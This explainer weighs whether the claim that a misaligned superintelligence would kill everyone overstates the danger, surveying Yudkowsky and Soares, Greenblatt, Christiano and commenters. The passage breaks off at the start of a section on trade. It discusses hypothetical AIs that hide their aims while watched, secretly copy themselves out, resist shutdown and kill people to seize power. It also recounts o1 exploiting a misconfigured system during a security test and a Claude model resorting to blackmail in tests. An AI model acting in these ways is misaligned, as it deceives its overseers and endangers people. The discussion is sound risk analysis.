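# Does saying "everyone dies" overstate the danger of misaligned AI?

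## What does the message that everyone dies claim?

Some researchers who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) believe that a system far more capable than any human, with aims that nobody meant to give it, would kill everyone. The best-known statement of this belief is the title of a book that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the problem for about two decades, and Soares is its president. Campaigners use the same message. The campaign group ControlAI writes in *Extinction from AI* that the word "extinction" "isn't exaggerated for effect", though it writes that everyone "could" die where Yudkowsky and Soares write "will".

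Other researchers also fear that AI systems will seize power, but they think some or most of humanity would survive. They expect that people would lose control over their future and that a great many would probably die. Whether "everyone dies" overstates the danger depends largely on which forecast is closer to the truth.

### The terms

A superintelligence is an AI that far outperforms the best humans at almost every mental task. LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of this debate, takes its definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 1997 of an intellect much smarter than the best human brains "in practically every field". Such a system could plan better than the best generals, do better research than the best biologists, and outperform experts in nearly every other field. Stockfish, the top chess program, does not qualify because it beats every human at chess but can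 do nothing else. Yudkowsky and Soares set a higher bar, an AI "smarter than humanity collectively", as quoted in Kraus (2025), *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and Adler stresses in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Yudkowsky and Soares are not describing today's AI systems.

An AI is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend and would reject. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with Mink, an imaginary chatbot whose makers want happy customers but train it to keep users chatting. Scott Alexander retells the story in a review on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. In the simplest version, Mink becomes superintelligent and maximises chatting by putting people in cages and forcing them to chat and express delight around the clock.

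In an AI takeover, misaligned AIs seize effectively all power from humans. The book's extended example is Sable, a fictional AI that secretly copies itself out of its developer's computers, starts a pandemic and ends by covering the Earth with power plants. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt uses a slightly narrower definition that leaves out cases where the AIs get their power by trading with humans and mostly keep their side of the deals.

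Extinction means that every human dies. Disempowerment means that humans permanently lose control over their future, whether or not they stay alive. Extinction therefore always brings disempowerment, but eight billion people could in principle survive disempowerment. In one version of the Mink story, the people in the cages have lost all control but are alive. In the next, Mink prefers synthetic chat partners to real ones and kills all humans. Alexander imagines a less grim form of disempowerment than the cages, in which humanity slowly fades into the background, as kings and nobles did in the modern era.

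Even "extinction" can be defined in different ways. Greenblatt counts it only if a takeover causes it within 300 years, and he counts people as dead if an AI rewires them, without their consent, into extremely different people. A stricter definition of death would give a lower estimate from the same forecast.

### How Yudkowsky and Soares reach their conclusion

The full thesis has conditions that the title leaves out. In the sentence that Kraus quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares say that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like the present understanding of AI, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." They don't claim that every conceivable superintelligence would kill. In MIRI's *The Problem*, their colleagues write that they expect safer ways of building AI to exist in principle, but as a long-term hope rather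 than a feature of near-term systems. The title is also not a forecast that somebody will build a superintelligence, though Yudkowsky and Soares think somebody eventually will unless governments step in.

Yudkowsky and Soares start their argument from the way companies make AI, and they describe large language models as "grown, not crafted". Engineers arrange billions of numbers in a repetitive structure, then run a procedure that adjusts those numbers as it works through trillions of words of text. They do not write the model line by line. The finished numbers determine how the model behaves, but nobody can tell what that behaviour will be by looking at them.

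Next, MIRI argues that training an AI to succeed produces something like wanting, in the sense of how it behaves rather than what it feels. A chess engine "wants" to win in that it defends its pieces, lays traps and finds another route when an opponent blocks the first. According to MIRI, any system that can finish long projects full of surprises has to work roughly this way, so a company that trains an AI for long projects also trains it to pursue an aim stubbornly.

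Yudkowsky and Soares use an analogy with evolution to explain why it is difficult to give an AI the right aim. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, and it left them with a taste for sugar and fat, which worked well enough until they invented junk food. They also invented contraception, which lets them have sex without passing on their genes. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to miss its target in the same way: a system could behave well while its developers are watching and still have aims that diverge from theirs once it has more options.

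An AI with the wrong aim would have reason to resist people, because they might switch it off or change its aim. Almost any aim is also easier to reach with more power and resources. The authors think that humanity in a conflict with such an AI would be like a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. They also don't think engineers could learn from their mistakes as they usually do, because engineers can test only AIs that are too weak to kill them, and what they learn must then work the first time on an AI that is strong enough to do so.

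The remaining step, from defeat to death, does not require the AIs to be malicious. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AIs do not care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect."

### Three claims in one title

It helps to pull this argument apart into three claims, each of which could be true or false on its own:

1. **Misalignment.** A superintelligence that developers build with present methods would pursue aims they did not intend and would reject.
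2. **Takeover.** A misaligned superintelligence would seize effectively all power from humans.
3. **Lethality.** A takeover would kill every human.

Most reviewers of the book have not separated the claim that everyone dies from the rest of its argument. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* finds three explicit premises in the book: that a superintelligence could destroy humanity, that it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and that all existing plans to prevent this are doomed. The second premise combines the claim that a superintelligence would have a strange aim with the claim that pursuing it would kill everyone. Kraus lists three questions that he thinks the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would manage to overthrow humanity, and what will happen in the world before anyone builds one. He does not ask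 what would happen to people after a successful overthrow.

But the claim that everyone dies needs its own argument, because an AI with total power over humans could kill them, ignore them or keep them around. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a premise about motives. In the online supplement to the book, under *Resources for Chapter 5*, they say that AI is "unlikely to care about us even a small amount". They grant that sparing humanity would take very little of a superintelligence's resources, but they argue, under the heading *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, that it would still need some reason to use them that way.

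Greenblatt agrees that all humans would die if the AIs had effectively all power, did not care about humans and had no outside incentive to keep them alive. He disagrees about how likely that much indifference is. The post *But why would the AI kill us?* sets out to explain why an AI that was "truly indifferent to humanity" would destroy all sentient life from Earth. A reader can accept that explanation and still doubt that an AI would be that indifferent.

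The chance of extinction depends heavily on how likely a takeover is to kill everyone. Suppose that someone builds a superintelligence with present methods, and take made-up figures of a 90% chance that it is misaligned and a 90% chance that it takes over if it is. The chance of takeover is then 81%. If a takeover has a 95% chance of killing everyone, the chance of extinction is about 77%. If that last figure is instead 25%, which is roughly Greenblatt's guess, the chance of extinction falls to about 20%, and there is a 61% chance that humans permanently lose power but at least some of them survive. Both forecasts are terrifying and give the same chance of takeover, but only the one with the 95% figure comes close to supporting the words "everyone dies".

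MIRI reports that its research leadership would put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. A chain of events can't be more likely than its least likely step. So if the forecast rests on this chain of events, they must be more than 90% sure of every step, including lethality.

Some writing by MIRI's staff makes a weaker claim. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on the institute's technical governance team, warns of AI systems capable enough to "permanently disempower humanity". It adds that this would "plausibly" lead to extinction, either because the AIs intend it or as a side effect. Their case for halting development does not require certainty at any step, since they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable.

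### Two kinds of critic

Many critics reject the argument well before it reaches the claim that everyone dies. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, are among the harshest. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they dispute the case for misalignment itself. They say evolution is a poor model for AI training because it can shape behaviour only through the genome, which holds very little information compared with a brain, whereas AI training adjusts every number in the network directly. They think the better comparison is with a child who grows up in a culture and reliably absorbs its values.

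They also review the evidence Yudkowsky and Soares offer for "alien" drives, such as a Claude model that resorted to blackmail in tests and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They think all of this behaviour is rare and bad in a distinctly human way. They expect developers to find and fix problems in successive versions, as carmakers and aircraft builders did, because AIs will pass through many stages between harmless and unstoppable.

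The point about evolution is serious. The point about human-like vices seems to me less reassuring than it is meant to be, because a superintelligence with the motives of a human dictator could want everyone else out of the way without being alien.

Other critics doubt different steps in the argument. Kraus thinks a misaligned superintelligence might fail to take over, because tighter security, constant monitoring by cheaper AIs and rival AI systems could all help prevent that. The reviewer in The Argument accepts the title as a conditional ("if anyone built that, everybody dies") but bets that nobody will manage to build it. Most of these critics reject, or at least doubt, a step that comes before the claim that everyone would die.

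The other kind of critic takes the prospect of a takeover seriously and expects survivors. Greenblatt, the clearest example, assumes in his notes that misaligned AIs have taken over and considers only what fraction of people would die. He calls it implausible that the answer is overwhelmingly likely to be everyone. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* takes a similar view. It presents permanent disempowerment as the expected outcome and total extinction as a remaining risk, mainly during the transitional period before AIs have an overwhelming advantage. Whether "everyone dies" overstates the danger is mainly a dispute between Yudkowsky and Soares and this second group, since the two sides can agree about everything up to the takeover and still disagree about whether everyone would then die.

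### What might be wrong with the message

People who call the message exaggerated may be making quite different complaints. One complaint is that the message is false because a takeover would leave survivors. Nobody can check that today, so in practice these critics are claiming that the message is probably false, and they have to support this with arguments about what the AIs would do and why.

A second complaint is that the message is overconfident. Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Kraus calls such confidence premature, but adds that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. A prediction can be overconfident even if it comes true, as when someone swears that a coin will land heads and it does. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, under *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, that they never meant the title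 to convey "complete certitude", though they still call extinction "overwhelmingly more likely" than survival.

The last complaint is that the message is ineffective, whether or not it is true. Officials might find it absurd and stop listening to its advocates, or it might frighten people into giving up. How audiences react to a warning doesn't show whether it is true or well calibrated, so evidence about their reactions cannot settle what a takeover would do to people. Alexander observes that both camps say what they honestly believe, and that each also happens to think its own wording is better public relations. The cautious camp thinks moderation preserves access to government, industry and universities, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of hedged statements and might respond to a plain one.

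## What would kill people in an AI takeover?

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt separates three reasons why people might die if misaligned AIs take over. The AIs' industry could make the Earth unlivable as a by-product. The AIs could kill people to win power or to hold on to it. Or they could want humans dead, or want to change them so drastically that it amounts to killing them. Any of these could kill billions, but they are not equally likely to kill everyone.

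*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) explains why a prediction of extinction is hard to support. People live all over the planet in very different circumstances, and some could adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to show why efforts to intervene, survive and adapt would all fail.

### Industrial expansion

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the most likely ending is one in which the AI "consumes the Earth for resources in pursuit of some end" and wipes out humanity along the way.

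More computers, factories and power plants would help an AI pursue almost any large aim. Once robots can build more robots, a shortage of workers no longer limits growth, and industry can keep doubling until it runs short of land, materials or energy. People need the same land and materials to live. Machines also turn nearly all the energy they use into heat, so enough of them could warm the planet until its oceans boiled. Greenblatt lists boiling oceans as one possible cause of death, along with AIs taking the living world apart for energy and material, killing people who are mildly in the way, or dismantling the Earth.

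An AI could kill people without hating them, just as a company that drains a marsh to build a warehouse kills the frogs without having anything against them. But Sienicki and Sienicki caution that whether an AI seeks resources at all depends on the system and its constraints, and that a capable AI won't necessarily seek power.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which nobody sets out to destroy humanity. Robots join the workforce as legal persons in 2030 and soon do almost all economically valuable work. In some countries, AI systems also hold elected office. Farming then becomes less profitable than covering the same fields with solar panels and other equipment for machines. Food runs short, and in some regions pollution rises enough to poison people but not harm machines. People protest, but they have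 neither the money nor the votes to change anything, and when some turn violent, the machines kill them as pests. Most of the others starve or die of other side effects within a few years.

Critch and Tsimerman introduce this as a scenario in which all humans die, yet at the end of the story only "most remaining humans" do. The inconsistency would matter to anyone defending the word "everyone", but it doesn't matter for their own purposes, because they define omnicide as killing all or almost all humans.

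Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent AI would use the Earth's resources even though space holds far more energy and material. It would have no reason to choose between them, so it would mine the asteroids and also strip the Earth, as long as the energy in living things exceeded the energy needed to collect it. Even if the AI left the Earth alone, the planet would freeze if the AI surrounded the Sun with collectors. Yudkowsky calculates in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) that leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight would mean giving up less than half a billionth of the Sun's energy, but an AI that cared nothing for people would not give up even that much.

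The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in a reply to Soares's post, says he thinks the energy in living things is negligible. He finds it far more plausible that very fast industrial growth would ruin the Earth's climate than that people would die because an AI had enclosed the Sun. The damage would then begin much earlier, while the AIs were still building up their industry on Earth.

If the AIs are completely indifferent, this route kills everyone. A remote village might outlast a war, but nobody can live for long without sunlight, farmland or liquid oceans. People survive only if something makes the AIs hold back. Greenblatt imagines an AI that cares a tiny amount about people and keeps them in shelters while it boils the oceans. Some AIs might also not want to grow fast, but that wouldn't help much if several AIs held power, because a single one that did want fast growth could ruin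 the Earth unless the others struck a deal with it or fought it. Greenblatt thinks this route is the most likely of his three to end in extinction.

AIs would have much more to lose by sparing humans if they were at war with each other. As a group, the AIs would lose almost nothing by growing a few days more slowly. But an AI fighting an equal could lose a large part of its eventual share of resources in those few days, so it would have a strong reason to take whatever people needed and ignore the damage. Even an AI that would have spared humans in peacetime might do this. Christiano considers such a conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage fairly easily.

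John-Clark Levin, who answered Greenblatt on LessWrong in 2026, doubts that people would die passively as factories spread. He argues that humans who saw that the oceans were about to boil would resist desperately. Either they would beat the AI before it became too strong, or the AI would exterminate them to end the threat. Levin thinks the AI could kill billions by accident and leave the rest alive only if it disarmed humanity almost instantly. It would also have to care enough about people to avoid killing them during the takeover, but not enough to stop its industry from killing billions afterwards.

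Levin is probably right that industrial expansion would often turn into open conflict. But humanity might lose its power without a fight even if the loss were gradual. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, people lose their jobs, then their political influence, and finally their food. By the time they revolt, they are too weak to threaten anyone.

### The takeover itself

On the second route, the AIs kill people because people oppose them. Mass killing might make a takeover more likely to succeed. If the AIs gained most but not all of the power, killing might also help them keep it. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. Greenblatt adds that the danger grows with the number of rogue AIs, since mass death only has to be useful to one of them. He thinks the takeover itself could kill most of humanity or almost nobody.

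A weaker AI would probably kill a larger share of people than a stronger one, because it would have more trouble securing victory while they were alive. Christiano also thinks killing to win a conflict is most plausible for weak AIs. They might threaten people to make them back down and then carry out the threats, or killing might be their only reliable way to stop people from being dangerous. A very powerful AI wouldn't have this problem. Christiano thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could use far less than a trillionth of its resources to push the chance of serious trouble from humans far below one in a billion. Another participant in that discussion argues that assigning several superintelligent AI police officers to every human would take few resources compared with keeping the human alive.

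Soares disagrees about the stronger AIs. People who had just built one superintelligence could build another, and the second might be a real rival to the first. He thinks it would be much easier for an AI to kill people than to monitor them closely enough to ensure they never build a rival.

A commenter under the Redwood Research notes takes the argument about weaker AIs further. The commenter argues that an AI only a little smarter than humanity collectively would be vulnerable to missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, so killing everyone, or nearly everyone, would make the rest of its plan simpler and more predictable. The commenter finds it plausible that people would survive a takeover only if a single AI suddenly got so far ahead that it could safely ignore them, and adds that Greenblatt is among those who find such a leap least likely. This is a good objection because, if progress is gradual,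 the first AIs that could take over would also be the ones most vulnerable to humans. The book's title would still apply to them, because they would meet the book's definition of a superintelligence.

Greenblatt's main reply compares an AI takeover to human coups. He thinks coups are surprisingly bloodless, that avoiding bloodshed is often the best plan for the people behind them, and that the same would hold for AIs. But coup leaders want a country to rule, so they need workers and taxpayers, while an AI with its own robots would need neither. Greenblatt answers that rulers of countries that live off minerals also need very few citizens. Another commenter points out that those rulers still have to sell the minerals, and mass murder can bring sanctions that stop them. An AI that didn't need to trade would not have that reason to avoid killing people.

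Greenblatt concedes that indiscriminate killing doesn't help human coups much but might help an AI takeover. This considerably weakens the comparison. Coups show that power can change hands with little killing when the winners wouldn't gain from more, but the two sides disagree about whether AIs would gain from it.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) examines what an AI would gain from people. It starts with a superintelligence that humans can punish, then considers one that is too strong to punish but competes with rivals for what humans produce, and finally removes the rivals. It argues that a misaligned AI far stronger than humans would not necessarily cause catastrophe. Its worst case is a powerful AI with no long-term stake in humanity.

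An AI that could run its own mines, power plants and chip factories would come close to that bleakest case, but one that still needed people to keep the electricity on would be foolish to kill them. A weak AI has the most reason to fear people, but it may also depend on them. The most dangerous period would therefore begin when robots could replace human workers and end when the AI had become too strong for people to threaten. No one knows how long that period would last.

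Greenblatt's argument that an AI could gather power slowly is better than the one about coups. His example is *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast in story form by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, in which the AIs kill people only at the end. By then, Greenblatt says, the killing makes almost no difference to whether the takeover succeeds. Killing people earlier would have added risk and provoked a stronger response, while waiting kept making the AIs more powerful. Sparing people might also help an AI keep human allies for a while. The argument is persuasive for an AI that has time, but less so for one that expects its developer to replace it next month or fears that a rival will move first.

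Another commenter worries about nuclear weapons, which could already kill a large part of humanity. A rogue AI might gain from a nuclear war if enough robots, power and factories survived for it to rebuild, especially if it thought it might otherwise act too late. Greenblatt replied that a large nuclear war would probably kill well under half of humanity, and guessed less than a quarter. He expects the initial exchange to kill fewer than a billion people directly, and he sees no strong argument that nuclear winter, the cold and dark that smoke from burning cities could cause, would kill far more.

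The commenter conceded after a chatbot roughly agreed with Greenblatt, and admitted to relying on a conversation from 2017. Neither cited a study of famine after nuclear war, so the exchange is weak evidence about the death toll. But the commenter had said from the start that extinction would depend mostly on whether the winning AI wanted humans to survive, and a lower death toll from the war does not change that.

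This route is therefore more likely to kill many people than to kill everyone. Greenblatt asks whether killing 90% of people would give an AI better odds than killing 30%, and it is even less clear that killing the last 1% would help. An AI has to defeat armies to remove a military threat. To prevent a rival superintelligence, it has to stop people from making advanced chips and running large data centres. Isolated farmers and fishermen pose neither threat, so an AI that killed only to protect itself would have little reason to hunt them down.

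Levin thinks such a middle outcome is unlikely. He argues that societies limit damage until their defences fail, after which it becomes catastrophic. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it is defeated. Similarly, he argues, humans would either detect and beat a hostile superintelligence early or lose every means of preventing total extermination. He compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle kill only some of the passengers.

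One weakness of the comparison is that humanity, unlike the passengers, doesn't share one cabin. Pandemics and genocides have also usually left survivors, even where defences collapsed. Levin argues more convincingly that a fast-improving AI could soon have far more power than it needed to kill everyone, much as nuclear powers could destroy city centres tens of thousands of times over within decades of Hiroshima. That would remove the practical obstacle to killing the last survivors, but the AI would still need a reason to do it. Even in Levin's worst outcome, the AI might keep a tiny remnant of humanity in something like a zoo.

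### A wish to kill or change people

An AI in training learns from a great deal of human writing and from human judgments of its answers. Greenblatt thinks it could therefore end up with aims that concern people in particular. For example, it might want everyone's approval and rewire their brains to get it. He also considers the possibility that an AI harms people to carry out a threat against another party who cares about them, which could leave those people worse off than dead.

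Greenblatt thinks such aims are possible but unlikely. It's hard to see why anyone would kill a group that had already lost all its power. He also expects that an AI that reflected on its aims would settle on something less specific than the condition of the humans who happen to be alive. For example, an AI that had learned to seek approval might decide that approval from any mind would do. This makes persecution less likely but doesn't make people safer, because an AI that had lost interest in humans could still kill them through industrial expansion.

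Greenblatt argues that an AI's faint wish to preserve humans could be enough to save them. One commenter under the Redwood Research notes replies that, by the same reasoning, a faint wish to do something else with the Earth could kill them. An AI might remake the planet to grow the economy, rescue its ecosystems or make it more beautiful, and leave no place for people. Greenblatt answers that keeping humans alive would take few resources, even if the AI destroyed the Earth. Soares has a related worry. He expects AIs that care slightly about something a bit like humans to build an improved imitation of humanity, which he doesn't count as survival.

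Levin gives more weight than Greenblatt to irrationality. He says that when present AIs defy people, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinating, psychotic or openly malicious persona. If future AIs fail in similar ways, some might try to kill everyone even if doing so badly damaged their own interests. This is a reasonable worry about a chatbot's behaviour, but it's uncertain whether an AI in such a state could plan and carry out a takeover.

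An AI is unlikely to have a wish of this kind, but such a wish could easily affect everyone. An AI that kills people for its own safety can stop once they are harmless, whereas an AI that wants no humans, or no unaltered ones, has a reason to continue until none are left. Greenblatt guesses that if such a wish led an AI to kill many people, humans would go extinct about half the time. His definition of death includes being changed without consent into someone else, so this extinction could leave eight billion people physically alive.

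## Would the AIs have reasons to spare people?

Both sides agree that wholly indifferent AIs would kill everyone, but Greenblatt and Christiano think the AIs may well have a reason to spare people. They argue that keeping people alive would take so few resources that almost any reason would be enough.

The argument that a misaligned AI might spare people has three premises. Sparing humanity would take less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. An AI with even a very small motive to spare people would give up that much. And there is a good chance that an AI would have such a motive, either because it cared slightly about people or because someone else who did would reward it for sparing them.

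### The price of sparing people

Keeping humans alive would take few resources in the long run. Yudkowsky notes in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that a human body runs on about 100 watts. All eight billion people would therefore need 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of even the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

For an AI, the main drawback of sparing people is delay. The universe is expanding, so the later an AI sets out, the fewer galaxies it can ever reach. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guesses that keeping people physically alive would slow the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. The AI could build at full speed until it had enough industry to make shelters, pause while it moved people into them, then continue. Keeping the Earth itself habitable would take longer, because the AI would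 have to do more of its building in space. Greenblatt estimates that delay at under three years, and probably under one.

By a rough calculation, an AI would lose very little by delaying to spare people. Suppose the reachable universe shrank steadily to nothing over ten billion years. A month is one part in 120 billion of that time, so a month's delay would lose the AI about that share of everything it could have had. Even a three-year delay would lose it less than a billionth. Christiano, in his reply to Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, also guesses a delay of about a month, and he puts the loss between a billionth and a trillionth. He adds that on MIRI's picture of progress, which he finds implausible, the delay would be only hours or days. If so, the people most confident of extinction should also expect the AI to lose the least by sparing us.

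These figures hold only for a patient AI. If an AI valued everything it got 1% less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would lose it about one part in 1,200 of that value, which is hundreds of thousands of times more than a billionth. Greenblatt concedes that a very small motive might not be enough if a month's delay reduced the value by much more than one part in a million. The loss would reach one part in a million if the AI discounted the future by only about 0.001% a year. Most people are far less patient than that, so this exception covers more cases than it seems to.

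Greenblatt replies that impatient AIs are less likely to take over. Much of what they wanted could lose its value before they finished taking over, and they would be more willing to accept a deal from humans. This argument works for a very impatient AI, but an AI that discounted the future by 1% a year would lose little by spending five years on a takeover and would still have a strong reason to avoid a month's pause.

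A pause would also set an AI back far more if it were at war or in an industrial race with its rivals, though Greenblatt thinks this matters only if the AIs fail to coordinate. A commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests that coordination might not help people either, because the AIs could agree to divide up the universe without including humanity in the negotiations.

### Would a small motive be enough?

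Yudkowsky argues that an AI wouldn't necessarily spare people just because doing so would take a tiny share of its resources. The sunlight that reaches the Earth is roughly the same share of the Sun's output as $77 is of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion. Arnault will not send $77 to whoever asks. He could spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted to, but his wanting it would explain nearly all of that choice, and the size of his fortune very little. He also couldn't satisfy everyone, because at $77 each he would run out of money before he had paid for three billion things, and there are far more possible things than that.

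Yudkowsky wrote the essay against people who think a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone just because the solar system is big, and the argument succeeds against them. Greenblatt and Christiano agree that the AI has to want people to survive, but they think it would not have to want this very much. Christiano also points out that humanity would stand out to an AI from countless other possible causes, because humans created it and dealt with it. He calculates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Most societies would spend much more than that on many things, such as protecting the environment or respecting gods that people are fairly sure don't exist.

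An AI might also leave people alone because it was easygoing and didn't want much. Yudkowsky thinks companies would not settle for such an AI. If OpenAI built one that escaped into the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. He expects training to make AIs stubborn, and cites a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model as an example. The server that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so o1 found a misconfigured control system, used it to launch a new copy of the server and had that copy print out the secret o1 was looking for. The test shows persistence at an assigned task, which is very different from wanting all of the Sun's energy. But the commercial argument is strong even without the test, because a single ambitious AI would be enough to put everyone in danger.

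A commenter under the Redwood Research notes raises a harder objection, that small motives by default have no effect. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys peaches every time, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. A billionth of the reachable universe could still be an entire galaxy, with a hundred billion stars. An AI that slightly liked having humans around could find something it would rather do with each galaxy, and so never save the Earth. The commenter thinks the small motive would matter only if the AI also had something like a taste for variety.

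Another commenter estimates that the matter needed to support one person in minimal comfort could, if turned into an ideal computer, do more computation in one second than all of today's computers could do in three billion years. An AI that valued computation would give up a great deal for each person it spared, even if the total was a tiny share of what it owned.

Greenblatt answers that he means an AI willing to give up a fixed share of its resources to spare people, rather than a fixed amount. Suppose an AI can reach N galaxies and would have to give up one of them to spare humanity. If it values human survival at a fixed v galaxies, it spares people only if v is greater than 1. If it is instead willing to give up a fixed share s of whatever it has, it spares people whenever s × N is greater than 1. With a billion galaxies in reach, s has to be only slightly more than a billionth. If the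 universe turns out to be ten times richer, so that the delay from sparing people loses the AI ten galaxies instead of one, the same share is still enough, but v would have to be ten times as large.

Greenblatt thinks people often care in this proportional way. Even someone who tries to do the most good overall probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. One critic replies that this describes humans and committees well, but is a poor description of AIs trained by trial and error. Another calls it "absolutely bonkers" to expect a superintelligence to be so insensitive to scale, because this would cripple many of its abilities.

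The point about abilities is weaker than it sounds. Someone who would refuse to commit murder for any sum of money can still count money, and an AI could calculate ruthlessly about engineering while keeping a rule against killing. But this shows only that such an AI is possible. Greenblatt agrees that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to favour the humans using some of it, but he doubts that every advanced mind would be like that.

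An AI could also have a reason to spare people and fail to act on it. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations hardly ever look after tiny priorities that take few resources and are unrelated to their other work. The commenter who compared peaches and apples adds that a long plan gives an AI many chances to change its mind. If saving the Earth took 50 steps and the AI had a 95% chance of sticking with the plan at each one, it would have only about an 8% chance of finishing. Greenblatt thinks such neglect is plausible but unlikely, partly because an AI running a vast industrial expansion might be better than a human organisation at handling small side projects.

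### Slight kindness

Christiano set out his case for kindness in the comments on another of Soares's posts, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. He uses "kindness" to mean respect for the preferences of weak beings that already exist, and he thinks humans have a little of it. For example, people care slightly about whether actual cows get what cows want, in addition to enjoying the sight of cows, a desire they could satisfy by designing prettier ones.

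Humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, and they turned out at least slightly kind. According to Soares's summary, Christiano infers that this one example might justify starting with about a 50% chance that another kind of mind would also be slightly kind. By this reasoning, arguments about how peculiar human history was might lower that chance to 10%, but not to 0.1%, especially since the kindness in question is so weak.

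According to Christiano, Yudkowsky thinks human kindness came from about ten accidents of our history. Among other things, people needed to trade favours, couldn't keep exact track of who their relatives were, and used empathy to understand one another. Yudkowsky thinks aliens might have a 5% chance of ending up kind by some similar route, and AIs almost none.

Christiano finds this unconvincing because nothing on the list shows that humans had unusually favourable conditions. If many different circumstances can each make a mind kinder, kindness is probably less rare than Yudkowsky thinks. Christiano adds that training on human writing and human approval might encourage kindness in AIs. This is a good reply to the claim that kind AIs are almost impossible, but it does much less to show that they are likely, because a system can learn to appear kind without caring about anyone.

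Soares worries instead that caring can aim at many different things. In *But why would the AI kill us?* he says that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable and reflects on its aims, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. He tests Christiano's idea on himself. He might pay $5 to give all the fish in the world what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them develop into wiser creatures that understood friendship. Another participant loathes factory farming and would spend a large part of their money to end it, yet wouldn't mind at all if the future had no chickens.

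Christiano replies that ordinary kind people who found that the creatures hated their help would try to help in some other way. Another commenter adds that someone afraid of harming aliens could leave them alone. The chicken example is also weaker than it seems, because a person can be content with a future without chickens and still refuse to slaughter the ones alive today. Driving humanity extinct would require an AI to kill people who are already alive.

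Still, an AI that wanted to leave people alone might change its mind after enough reflection. One commenter under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* asks why a mind that thought hard about its values would favour the beings that happened to be alive in 2022 over better ones it could create. Christiano says this is a prediction about what humans would want if they thought for long enough, and he doesn't believe they would abandon 99% of their kindness. Someone else argues that an AI with any kindness would refuse any change to itself that it could foresee finding horrifying. The first commenter answers that the change could horrify humans without horrifying the AI. Many people have reasoned their way, step by step, into moral views that appal others but not themselves.

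Respect for boundaries may be a more likely reason for AIs to spare people than affection for humans. A commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* thinks an AI trained on human culture could easily learn not to trample on existing beings, whether people or intelligent octopuses. Such an AI would not want to create more humans, so it would not be tempted to do what Soares fears and replace existing people with an improved version. It might leave people only a small corner of the universe, or a virtual world.

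Sceptical commenters on the Redwood Research notes say that giving an AI just a little respect for people is a very narrow target for training to hit. One asks why, if training hit it so easily, developers couldn't solve alignment by strengthening that respect. Greenblatt claims only that such a small preference is reasonably likely even if companies do no more for safety than makes commercial sense. The question doesn't refute that claim, because an AI could respect people enough to give them a shelter and take everything else, and nobody has shown how to turn such a weak preference into a dominant one.

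A more serious problem is that an AI with a trillionth of its motivation devoted to concern for the weak could equally have a trillionth devoted to the pleasure of watching its enemies suffer or exercising arbitrary power. The commenter who raises this under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* might prefer that the AI kill everyone than live with the combined result of its wishes. Christiano agrees that an AI's wishes about people could conflict with their own. He objects only to the claim that it would care so little about what happens to people that it would use them for their atoms.

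That is a large concession, because if an AI acts even on wishes worth a billionth of its resources, we can't tell which of its conflicting wishes about people it will follow just from how little it would need to keep them alive. Even a benevolent AI might spread its concern widely. One commenter imagines an AI that cares about whales and chimpanzees as much as about humans, and says that protecting all of them, with the ecosystems they depend on, would take far more resources than sheltering people. Greenblatt accepts the point but expects an AI to care more about what humans want.

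### Trade

Even an AI with no kindness might spare people if it got something in return. In the simplest case, people could work for it. According to the economic principle of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything.

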